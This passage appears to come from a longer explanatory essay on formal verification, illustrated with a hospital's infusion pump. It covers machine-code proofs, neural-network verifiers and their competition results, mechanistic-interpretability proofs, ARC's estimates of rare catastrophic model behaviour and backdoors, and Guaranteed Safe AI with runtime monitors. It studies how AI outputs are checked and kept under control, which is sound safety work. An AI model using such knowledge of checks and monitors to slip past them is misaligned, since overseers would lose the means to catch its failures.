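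A bug found by testing is conclusive, since anyone can run the input and watch the program fail. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, especially after only a weekend's work. Attackers can also ignore the verified code and target only the shim layer and the runtime. The hospital should therefore have testers focus on those parts of the pump, and treat the number of successful runs only as a measure of ordinary reliability.

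### Proofs about machine code

Proving the theorem about the machine code makes the trusted base smaller. Palmskog, Lindner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Verification of RISC-V Binaries Using Symbolic Execution in HolBA*, illustrate this with a C function that adds 1 to a 64-bit number. The compiler turns it into two instructions:

```
addi a0, a0, 1    add 1 to register a0
ret               return to the caller
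```

The specification mentions only the processor's registers:

> if a0 holds v at the start, then a0 holds v + 1 at the end, wrapping round at 2^64.

The proof uses the formal description of `addi`. If the compiler had mistakenly produced `addi a0, a0, 2`, the proof would fail, so the user doesn't have to trust the compiler or a formal account of C. Palmskog and colleagues also verified 81 instructions of hand-written code that an operating-system kernel uses to save and restore a program's registers.

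Kaashoek and Zeldovich built their proof about the xv6 kernel on a framework for machine code called MachCSL. To find out what users must trust, they had Rocq list every definition behind the theorem about what appears on the screen. Their own definitions came to 4,627 lines. The official model of a RISC-V processor, written in a language called Sail, added about 21,000 lines after translation into Rocq. Users must also trust that translation, Rocq's proof checker, and a short program that copies the kernel's bytes into Rocq. If the program copied them wrongly, the theorem would be about a different kernel.

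A failure in part of the proof revealed the bug in the processor model. Each core uses a table that records which memory a program may access. In the model, one core could remove an entry and another could accidentally restore it. A second bug appeared when an AI agent moved the proof from Rocq to Lean. In Sail, evaluating "A and B" skips B if A is false, but the Lean translation of the model ran B anyway, including any changes B made to the machine.

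To test their model further, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 small programs on a software emulator, a physical chip and a simulated processor design, skipping any that a platform did not support. They found 35 differences from the model. Many did not matter to xv6, but the model's disk always handled requests in order, while the emulated disk sometimes reordered them. They had to correct the model and repair the affected proofs.

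The chip also kept running old instructions after new ones had replaced them in memory, until the program told it to refresh its instruction cache. The first published version of the model had no such cache, so a kernel could satisfy every theorem about that model and still run old instructions on the chip. With the cache included, the proof requires xv6 to refresh it after loading a program, which xv6 had failed to do.

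The xv6 theorem assumes that one core's writes reach the other cores in order. The RISC-V standard also permits chips that reorder writes, and the theorem does not cover xv6 on those chips.

Zellic's proof about a complete x86 program assumes a processor that matches the one in Zellic's test machine. The standard C library chooses different machine code for different processors, and a proof about the machine code has to cover the routine that actually runs. On the processor that Leip describes, the library's routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. A simpler library compiled for RISC-V does the same job in 14 instructions.

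It also assumes that certain memory requests to the Linux kernel never fail and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. Even then, the theorem allows the program to crash while starting up. If the hospital received a proof like this, it would have to check that the pump contains the right processor and find separate evidence about the operating system. The xv6 proof covers the operating system but relies on models of the disk and other devices.

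### Fetzer's objection

Even a proof about machine code does not cover the physical machine that runs it. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program Verification* (1988) that this makes verifying programs impossible in principle. He was disputing the computer scientist Tony Hoare's claim that all the consequences of running a program could be deduced from its text alone. According to Fetzer, people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn what physical processes do only from experience.

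In *Editorial Process Verification* (1989), ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They said that nobody in the field claimed verification gave an absolute guarantee, and that Fetzer had ignored work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware. Fetzer replied that real compilers and hardware are physical too, so the same objection applies to them. He thought people should not pursue verification in the false belief that it can guarantee how a program will perform, but he did not consider it useless.

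*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) discusses some calmer replies. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young argued that physical logic gates behave so much like their mathematical counterparts that the difference hardly matters. They saw verification as a science that makes accurate predictions about programs. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides and said that advocates of verification had oversold it.

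Barwise regarded verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the real thing to the extent that the model fits it, and the evidence for the fit usually comes from experience. He thought models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, is less patient and wonders how a trained logician could have made such an argument.

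Fetzer was right that a proof alone cannot guarantee what a physical pump will do. Neither can any engineering calculation, or an engineer's understanding of how the pump works. His objection therefore gives the hospital a reason to ask for evidence that the model fits, such as the 77 test programs for xv6, but no reason to prefer understanding to proof.

### An error budget

The hospital can combine its remaining doubts in a rough calculation. Call the assumptions A₁ to Aₖ, and suppose the pump is certain to be safe if all of them are true. Then it can be unsafe only if at least one is false, so

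> P(unsafe) ≤ P(A₁ is false) + … + P(Aₖ is false).

The assumptions don't have to be independent, because the chance that at least one is false is never more than the sum of their separate chances of being false. The numbers below are invented. Each is the chance that an assumption is false in a way that could matter during the pump's lifetime.

| Assumption | Original | Better proof checker | Better specification |
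|---|---|---|---|
| The specification captures what the hospital wants | 5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| The formal language and compiler are right | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The runtime and operating system work as described | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The processor model is accurate and the chip follows it | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Staff use the pump as expected | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| The proof checker did not accept a false proof | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.1% |
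| Nobody has overlooked another assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| **Upper limit on the chance that the pump is unsafe** | **12.6%** | **12.501%** | **10.1%** |

Making the proof checker a hundred times as reliable lowers the limit by about a tenth of a percentage point, while halving the doubt about the specification lowers it by 2.5 points. With these numbers, the hospital would do better to pay a nurse and a Lean expert to test the specification than to commission another proof checker. A proof about the machine code could lower the limit by up to one point, because it would remove the language and compiler from the list.

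The true risk may be well below the limit, since a false assumption often does no harm. But some of the figures, including the one for the proof checker, would be much too low if the supplier were trying to cheat. The last assumption is also hard to put a number on. The people who built Verdi probably never considered how much memory a function needs to call itself 500,000 times.

Each extra assumption adds to the total risk, but a second safeguard can multiply that risk by a factor less than one. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) consider a system with two channels, either of which can keep it safe. Channel A is ordinary software that presumably has faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail. In the pump, A could be the main program and B a small verified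 cut-off that stops the flow at the dose limit.

It would be wrong to multiply the failure rates of A and B, because both might fail on the same difficult cases. Littlewood and Rushby use the probability that B is imperfect instead. If B is perfect, the system never fails. If B is imperfect, the worst possibility is that it fails every time A does. So, on any one dose,

> P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B is not perfect).

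If A fails on one dose in 10,000 and there is a 5% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one dose in 200,000. The 5% can come from an error budget like the one above.

*Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* describes another use for this number, which is judging whether a single system will run for its whole lifetime without failing. A program that fails on one dose in a million has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million doses, but a program with a 95% chance of being perfect has at most a 5% chance of failing, however many doses it gives.

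Multiplying the two numbers needs some care when they are uncertain. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues note in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that a person's beliefs about A and B may be linked. If the hospital found that it had described its requirements badly, it would have to doubt both channels. If it had entered the wrong dose limit in both, the cut-off would let through the same overdose as the main program.

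## Proving things about trained networks

So far the pump has run ordinary code. Suppose the supplier now adds a trained network that recommends a dose from the patient's readings. Proving things about the network may still be hard, even though all of its weights are in a file and its arithmetic is simpler than that of most programs.

The difficulty comes from the network's ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero. A unit is off when its sum is negative and on otherwise. If we know which units are on, the network reduces to a linear formula, and finding its largest output is routine. But a network with 300 units has 2^300 combinations, about 2 × 10^90, and we can't tell from reading the weights which of them can occur.

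### Bounding a network with two hidden units

A tiny dosing network takes a pain score x from 0 to 4 and outputs a dose in millilitres per hour.

```
h1   = max(0, x - 1)
h2   = max(0, x - 2)
dose = h1 - h2
```

The dose is 0 for scores up to 1, rises to 1 at a score of 2, and stays at 1 for higher scores. Suppose the hospital wants a proof that the dose never exceeds 2.

The simplest method, interval bounds, tracks the smallest and largest value each quantity could take. When x is between 0 and 4, h1 is between 0 and 3, and h2 is between 0 and 2. The dose is therefore at most 3 − 0 = 3. This bound is true, but too loose to prove the limit. A dose of 3 would require h1 to be 3, which happens only at a pain score of 4, and h2 to be 0, which happens only at a score of 2 or less. The bound is loose because the method treats h1 and h2 as if they could vary independently, although both depend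 on the same x.

Splitting the range of x into pieces recovers some of what was lost:

| Pain score | h1 | h2 | Bounds on the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 3 |
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 to 4 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 3 |
| 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 3 to 4 | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |

The pieces 0 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4 cover every score, and the dose is at most 2 in each, so the limit holds. Proving a limit of 1.5 would require pieces half as wide above a score of 2. A limit of 1 is also true, but no amount of splitting would prove it, because any piece of width w above 2 gives an upper bound of 1 + w.

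Halving the width of each piece of the input range doubles the work for a network with one input and multiplies it by 32 for a network with five. A colour photo of 32 by 32 pixels gives a network 3,072 inputs. If each input's range is cut in half once, the number of boxes to check has 925 digits.

A verifier can also check each combination of on and off units separately. If both are off, the dose is 0. If only h1 is on, x is between 1 and 2 and the dose is x − 1, which is at most 1. If both are on, the dose is (x − 1) − (x − 2) = 1. h2 cannot be on by itself. This gives the exact maximum, 1, but the number of cases can double with every unit.

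Modern verifiers put off splitting by bounding each unit with a sloping line instead of a pair of numbers. For scores between 0 and 4, h1 is never above 3x/4, and h2 is never below 3(x − 2)/4. So

> dose ≤ 3x/4 − 3(x − 2)/4 = 1.5.

The x cancels, and the limit of 2 follows without splitting. The verifier can choose the slope of the line under h2. A slope of 0 gives a bound of 3 and a slope of 1 gives a bound of 2, so the verifier searches for the slope that gives the tightest bound. It splits only if that bound is still too loose.

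No known verification method is fast on every network. One can encode any 3-SAT puzzle, a kind of logic puzzle, as a small ReLU network that produces a certain output exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle, and nobody knows a method that is.

### From aircraft advice to image classifiers

In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a verifier for ReLU networks. It searches for an input that makes the network violate a given requirement. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample, and if it shows that none exists, the requirement holds. In *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*, Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues call such methods complete, because given enough time these methods always reach an answer. Incomplete methods, such as interval bounds, scale better but sometimes fail to prove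 a true statement.

Katz and colleagues tried Reluplex on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 units and about 13,000 weights. It takes five inputs describing the situation in the air and scores five pieces of advice, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. A requirement might be that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, "no turn needed" never gets the lowest score. The inputs are ordinary physical quantities, so an engineer can write this requirement as a few inequalities.

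The 45 networks and ten requirements give 186 problems, since some requirements apply to only one network. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools have now solved all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. The requirement held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

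One of the three, Vibecheck, came second in the whole competition. Two researchers had built it in two months, with Claude Code writing the program. The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the sloping lines described above, together with splitting. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main part of the competition, 1,982 with a proof and 1,182 with a counterexample. These are some of its results:

| Network | Weights | Requirement | Problems | Proved | Refuted |
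|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice stays within stated limits | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Sentence classifiers, including one for medical questions | 4,000 | Rephrasing does not change the class | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Two small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Class survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Class survives small pixel changes | 45 | 0 | 36 |
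| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Class survives changes to chosen pixels | 18 | 18 | 0 |

The largest network here was one of the easiest to verify, so size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Difficulty depends more on how many units could be either on or off within the region that the requirement covers. In the dosing network, both units are on for every score between 2.5 and 3.5, so the network is linear there and needs no splitting. A very small change to a photo likewise leaves most units as they were. Another benchmark in the competition uses networks that have been rewritten so that more units could be either on or off. The rewritten networks compute exactly the same function as the originals but are harder to verify.

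Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this usually makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues describe networks that sort small photos into ten classes. One, trained to withstand a change of 2/255 in every pixel, classified 84% of test photos correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% of the photos that no such change would make the answer wrong. A network of the same design, trained to withstand 8/255, was right on only 57% and provably right on 35%. A hospital would have to decide whether a slightly more provable network is worth having if it is wrong more often.

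The competition is growing. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted eight teams and 25 benchmarks, and a year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks. Large language models, which can have hundreds of billions of weights, are still far out of reach. Verifiers cannot yet handle even GPT-2, a 2019 language model slightly smaller than VGG16, so Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, had to verify parts of it one layer at a time.

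### When the verifier is wrong

Network verifiers have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or came without a valid counterexample. Agate gave 955 such answers, mainly because a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT gave 94 and α,β-CROWN gave one.

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. An answer of "the requirement holds" is harder to check, because the competition does not yet require tools to supply a proof that a separate program could check. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a longer-term goal. For now, someone who relies on such an answer usually has to trust the whole verifier, which the de Bruijn criterion was meant to avoid.

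This leaves one result on the vision transformers in doubt. A tool called ACT reported that the requirement held for all 200 photos, whereas α,β-CROWN could prove it for only 123. ACT might be better on these networks, but a tool that always answered "holds" would probably have got full marks too, because the people who set the problems had removed photos with known counterexamples. ACT gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the competition.

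To catch such errors, some benchmarks contain problems whose answers the organisers know in advance. One uses 100 3-SAT puzzles, 50 with a solution and 50 without. Another hides counterexamples where the usual searches are unlikely to find them, and α,β-CROWN lost its points on that benchmark.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but a computer rounds the result of each operation, and adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. An output just below the limit in exact arithmetic might be just above it on the machine, in which case the proof would not hold for the network as it runs. PyRAT, which came third, allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. The competition's organisers specified the exact software used to judge counterexamples, but they acknowledge that this makes borderline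 cases reproducible without settling which answer is right.

### Specifying what a network should recognise

Most requirements for image classifiers have the same form. Let N be the network, x a particular photo and ε a small number. Then

> for every x′ in which each pixel is within ε of its value in x, N(x′) = N(x).

This requirement is easy to write down but weak. A network that labels everything "pedestrian" satisfies it for every photo. Requiring the correct label rules out such a network, but somebody has to supply that label, so the requirement covers only labelled photos and their near-copies. It does not cover a new photo of the same pedestrian taken a second later.

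People who want a pedestrian detector want something more like this:

> for every photo x, N(x) = "pedestrian" exactly when x shows a pedestrian.

Nobody knows how to write "x shows a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels. A program that computed it would itself be a pedestrian detector, and we would need a reason to trust it. So developers train a network on labelled examples instead. But a colour camera with 1,000 by 600 pixels can produce 256^1,800,000 different images, and any set of examples covers almost none of them.

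Some of the competition's benchmarks are meant to test properties closer to what people care about. In one, a second network generates slanted versions of a handwritten digit, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier reads all of them correctly. α,β-CROWN proved this for 64 of 72 problems and refuted it for the other eight. The proof covers only the slanted digits that the second network can generate, so that network becomes part of the specification, and somebody has to judge whether its output resembles real handwriting.

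In another benchmark, a robot's camera moves slightly while pointed at an object indoors. α,β-CROWN proved the required property in 93 of 100 problems, but the movements are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

The sentence classifiers in the table have a similar weakness. Each sentence becomes a list of 30 numbers. The researchers generated several rephrasings of a sentence, converted them in the same way, and drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained them all. To pass, the classifier must give every point in the box the same class. But the box can contain points that match no sentence, so some of the 662 counterexamples may be harmless. The box can also leave out rephrasings that the researchers didn't generate.

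One way around the problem is to specify the whole car's behaviour instead of the camera's. Engineers can write a requirement that doesn't refer to pixels, such as "The car never comes within a metre of anything while moving", and try to work out from it what the detector has to get right. To do this, they need a mathematical model of roads, brakes and people.

The hospital's dosing network would be closer to ACAS Xu than to a pedestrian detector, since its inputs are numbers such as weight and heart rate. The property "the dose stays below the limit" is easy to state, and a small verified cut-off could enforce it without any proof about the network. But "the dose is right for this patient" is as hard to specify as "x shows a pedestrian".

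### Short proofs from knowing the mechanism

The proofs in the competition mostly cover small regions of the input space and use little beyond the network's weights and layout. A proof about every possible input seems to need more. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies what such a proof requires, using a task small enough to check every input.

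They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and the networks were right on 99.92% of them on average. The theorem in each case has the form

> the network is right on at least a fraction b of all inputs.

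Gross and colleagues first worked out how the networks find the largest of four numbers. Each network has a single attention step, which takes a weighted average of what the four numbers contribute. A number's weight grows about 3.4-fold with each increase of 1. In 7, 50, 23, 12, practically all the weight falls on 50, which the network then copies to the output. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference, and another part of the network, which passes the last number straight to the output, has little effect.

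They then wrote 102 kinds of proof that used this explanation to different degrees. Each has a general argument, which people can read, that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates the accuracy. The rest of the proof is a record of that calculation for one particular network. Three numbers describe each proof:

- Its length is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.
- Its tightness is the proved accuracy b divided by the true accuracy.
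- The understanding behind it is measured by what remains unexplained, which is the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure are right.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every input. It assumes nothing about the mechanism, so it leaves all 2^30 output scores unexplained (64 for each of the 2^24 inputs).

The next proof uses the fact that attention takes an average. Suppose the network is right on 7, 50, 7, 12 and on 23, 50, 23, 12, and on a few similar sequences. Then it must also be right on 7, 50, 23, 12, because the network cannot do worse on a mixture of sequences than on the worst of those sequences. So the proof only has to check sequences made from the largest number, the last number and at most one other. This reduces the calculation from about 140 trillion operations to about 34 million.

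Even shorter proofs use the rest of the explanation. For example, attention depends mainly on a number's size, so these proofs can treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst case for them.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, on average | Values left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Sequences with at most three different numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
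| Shorter proof using the full explanation | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| The same, with cruder worst-case sums | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Simplified weights with crude error bounds | 2^22 | 0.0003% | 2^13 |

The fourth row loses half the bound for the same reason that interval bounds failed on the dosing network. When two parts of a sum depend on the same number, taking the worst case of each part separately can assume two different values for that number. Gross and colleagues reduced this loss by moving the average effect of one part into the other before taking the worst cases.

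Gross and colleagues concluded that shorter proofs both require and provide more understanding. The evidence that they require it is good at the top of the table, where reducing the number of unexplained values from 2^30 to 2^14 made the proof about four million times shorter. Among the short proofs the relationship is weaker, and Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive. They also found that a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. Across the 151 networks, proofs of the same kind tended to give higher bounds for networks that better fit the simple explanation of attention.

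With four numbers, a computer can run every input, so a short proof is unnecessary. With 20 numbers, there are 2^120 inputs, and running them all would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. In this case, a proof about every input is possible only with an understanding of the mechanism. The proof based on three-number sequences uses that understanding. It took under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of 88% on average.

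This does not always hold, since Swords and Davis proved the bit-counting routine correct without such understanding. The understanding also doesn't have to be a person's. If an AI worked out the mechanism and wrote a proof that used it, the hospital could check the proof without learning anything about how the network works.

### What stopped the proofs from getting shorter

The main obstacle was small errors that add up. The weights that control attention are the product of four grids of numbers. Gross and colleagues could replace this product with its one dominant pattern and lose little. To shorten the proof further, they tried replacing each grid separately before multiplying. Each replacement left a small error with no visible structure, so the proof had to assume that the errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real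 error, which made the theorem worthless.

Suppose we add up 10,000 errors, each either +1 or −1. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically around 100 in size. But without a proof that they are unrelated, we can only guarantee that the total is between −10,000 and 10,000. This gap between the typical error and the provable bound can arise in many layers of a large network. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel, in which case better interpretability would not help.

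They also failed to shorten the part of the proof about copying, the part of the mechanism they understood least. Their networks had only one layer and no ReLU units, which most networks contain. They planned to try a one-layer transformer with ReLU units next, trained on clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 can equal 2.

Other researchers have since used verification to test explanations instead of using explanations to shorten proofs. People often interpret a language model by training a simpler network to imitate one layer and then studying the imitation. Ladner and Althoff proved limits on how much the imitation's output can differ from the real layer's when someone paraphrases the input sentence. When they trained an imitation of one GPT-2 layer with verification in mind, the proved limit fell by about 90%. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes similar guarantees about attention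 in the first two layers of GPT-2, with verification taking about one second per example for the first layer. These theorems cover only a region around particular sentences, unlike the theorems about the largest number, which cover every input.

### Replacing the network with code

If a network has learned a simple method, one could write that method as ordinary code and verify the code. According to Gross and colleagues, Eric Michaud and colleagues automated this in 2024 for very small recurrent networks, which process their input one item at a time and store information about earlier items.

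Imagine such a network that reads a string of bits and reports whether the number of 1s is odd. Its memory is a single number. A researcher records it over many runs and finds that it is always close to 0.1 or 0.9, and that it switches from one to the other whenever the network reads a 1. This suggests the following program:

```
s = 0
for each bit b:
    s = (s + b) mod 2
return s
```

A verifier could prove this program correct almost instantly. But the proof applies only to the program, and the network may behave differently. Its memory might drift a little with each bit, so that after 10,000 bits it settles near 0.5 and the answers become unreliable. To extend the proof to the network, someone would have to prove that the network and the program always agree, which is another network-verification problem.

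The hospital can avoid this by running the program and discarding the network. Training is then only a way to find the program, and extraction mistakes do no harm as long as the verifier catches them. This approach requires a specification for the program, and it works only if a reasonably short program exists. There might well be one for a dosing rule, but there probably isn't one for recognising pedestrians, since programmers have had limited success writing one by hand.

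### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded the work of Gross and colleagues, hopes to avoid the problem of accumulating errors by giving up certainty. Its researchers study heuristic arguments, which estimate a quantity by assuming that things are unrelated until someone finds a connection.

For example, suppose two units in a network are each on for one input in 1,000. Without more information, a proof can show only that both are on for at most one input in 1,000, since they might always go together. Assuming the units are independent, a heuristic argument gives an estimate of one in a million. If someone then notices that both units respond to the same word, the estimate goes up. A heuristic estimate can be wrong at any stage, but having many layers in the network doesn't by itself make it useless.

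ARC wants to use such estimates to find out how often a model would do something catastrophic. Running the model on random inputs and counting the catastrophes is hopeless when they are very rare. The *ARC progress update* describes how the organisation narrowed its aim in 2025 to doing better than random sampling. Its researchers conjecture that a method that works from the network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well and with the same amount of computation. ARC eventually plans to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably small, according to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*.

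The summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that, in earlier experiments, methods that use the network's internals outperformed naive sampling. The most accurate of them still relied on sampling, but chose inputs that were likely to trigger the rare event. The team then turned to a simpler case, untrained networks with random weights.

*Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center, gives the results for those networks. With about as much computation as running a network on N random inputs, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%. If N is a million, such an event happens once in 100 million runs. Testing a million random inputs would have a 99% chance of missing it and giving an estimate of zero.

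This is an advantage over sampling, but random weights are probably the most favourable case, because training creates relationships between many of a network's units. ARC also used its estimates to train one network to imitate another, which worked, but no better than ordinary training. *Returning to ARC*, a post by the organisation's new executive director, calls the whole programme an ambitious bet.

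Even a good estimate would be narrower in scope than a proof. It gives the chance of failure on inputs drawn at random from some distribution, so, like a clean result from fuzzing, it is weak evidence that a network has no backdoor.

It would not make the network understandable either. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* warns that the explanation behind an estimate could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would produce the estimate from the explanation, and the hospital would have to decide whether to trust the algorithm.

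## Stating safety in the world

A proof about the dosing network can show that the dose stays within limits, but the hospital cares about what the dose does to the patient. To prove anything about the patient, somebody has to describe more than the software in mathematics. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out a general procedure for doing this. The seventeen authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, require three parts:

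- A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can check.

Let M(s, a) be the set of futures that the model allows if the AI produces output a when the world is in state s. The certificate establishes that

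> every future in M(s, a) satisfies the safety specification.

A weaker certificate gives an upper limit on the probability that the specification fails. Either way, the model has to include every effect that matters to the specification.

The verifier can examine the AI once, or it can check each output before it takes effect. Checking outputs avoids the difficulty of proving things about a large network's weights, because the proof is about the proposed action. Somebody still has to understand the world model well enough to trust it, though nobody has to understand the AI. Dalrymple and colleagues think the world model may often be easier to understand than the AI. They compare this to chess, where the rules are much simpler than a program that plays well.

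### Keeping a tank below 10 bar

Suppose the hospital stores compressed air for its ventilators in a steel tank, and an AI decides each second whether to run the compressor. The safety specification is that the pressure never exceeds 10 bar. An engineer writes this world model:

- While the compressor runs, the pressure rises by at most 0.2 bar a second.
- While the compressor is off, the pressure does not rise.
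- The gauge is never wrong by more than 0.1 bar.

The model allows the wards to use any amount of air instead of predicting how much they will use, since using air only lowers the pressure. Nora Ammann, one of the seventeen authors, calls this kind of model a sound overapproximation in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. It includes everything that could really happen, and perhaps some things that couldn't.

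Suppose the controller runs the compressor for the next second only if the gauge reads 9.7 bar or less. At such a reading, the true pressure is at most 9.8 bar, so a second later it is at most 10. If the gauge reads more than 9.7, the compressor stays off and the pressure does not rise. A tank that starts at or below 10 bar therefore never exceeds 10 bar. With a threshold of 9.8 bar, the proof would fail, because the true pressure could be 9.9 and then rise to 10.1.

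The verifier can also check requests one at a time. If the AI asks to run the compressor for n seconds, the verifier approves the request only if

> gauge reading + 0.1 + 0.2n ≤ 10.

A request for five seconds passes at a reading of 8.8 bar, because the pressure can reach at most 9.9, but fails at 9.3, because the pressure could reach 10.4. This check works even if the AI is a network nobody understands.

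A controller that never ran the compressor would meet this specification. To keep the ventilators supplied, the hospital could also require the pressure to stay above 6 bar. But the engineer would then need to assume a limit on how much air the wards use, so the model would have to cover more of the world.

### Levels of rigour

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked.

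| Level | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess the system | Improvised tests |
| 2 | Machine-learned causal models, tested against human-made ones | Ordinary language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
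| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties | Tests filled in at random from a template |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic, with trained networks to recognise some human concepts | Fuzzing that sees only inputs and outputs |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Parts written by AI and audited by people | Fuzzing that also uses internal states |
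| 6 | – | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties | A search that would eventually cover every input |
| 7 | – | Everything people might want, in every context | The same, but starting where failures seem likeliest |
| 8 | – | – | The same, with a known limit on what remains uncovered |
| 9 | – | – | A proved upper limit on the chance of failure |
| 10 | – | – | The same, with a proof short enough for people to read |

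The tank's model is at about level 3 if experts have audited it. Its specification is also at level 3, and its verifier is at level 10 because the proof has only two cases. Dalrymple and colleagues say strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. They consider level 9 enough for formal proofs, since people need to understand only the program that checks the proof. But a high level for one of these three parts doesn't make up for a low level for another. A level 10 proof about a level 1 simulator would still depend on a simulator nobody could inspect.

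### When the model is wrong

The proof is valid, but its second assumption models the tank incorrectly. Air in a closed tank gains pressure as it warms, so if the room heats up from 20 to 35 °C, the pressure in a tank at 9.9 bar rises above 10.4 bar even with the compressor off.

The engineer could add temperature to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model allows and switches to a simple backup system when the two differ. In the warm room, the monitor would detect the pressure rising with the compressor off, and the backup could open a relief valve. But if the gauge got stuck at 9 bar, the monitor might not detect the fault, because the model allows the wards to use air as fast as the compressor supplies it, which would also produce a constant reading.

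Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that mistakes like this are unavoidable. He points out that engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. By one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so verifying it leaves the other 80% unaddressed. Dickson expects proofs about AI in the physical world to cover, at best, rough approximations of its behaviour over short periods.

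Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. This is a good answer for the tank, because an engineer can measure how fast the compressor fills it and add a margin. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including doubt about the model in the calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

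> (1 − ε)^n.

With one-second steps and an ε of one in a million, the formula gives a guarantee of 92% for a day but almost zero for a year. A guarantee of 99.9% for a year would need an ε of about three in 100 billion, which nobody could establish by watching a tank. The formula is pessimistic, since a wrong model often does no harm, but it shows why Dickson doubts guarantees over long periods.

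Ammann addresses this by looking only a few steps ahead. The verifier checks that the AI will leave the tank in a state from which the backup can still keep it safe, then checks again a moment later. This makes the proofs much easier, but errors in the model can still accumulate unless somebody also keeps checking the model.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops a widely used software-testing tool, objects more generally in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the framework only moves the problem, because people now have to be convinced that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time listing possible threats and examining each directly. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit.

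Hatfield-Dodds is right that the problem shifts from judging the AI to judging the world model, but that shift can help. An engineer can test the tank's three assumptions with a stopwatch and a second gauge, which is far easier than judging a network with millions of weights. The objection becomes serious when the world model is as hard to judge as the AI.

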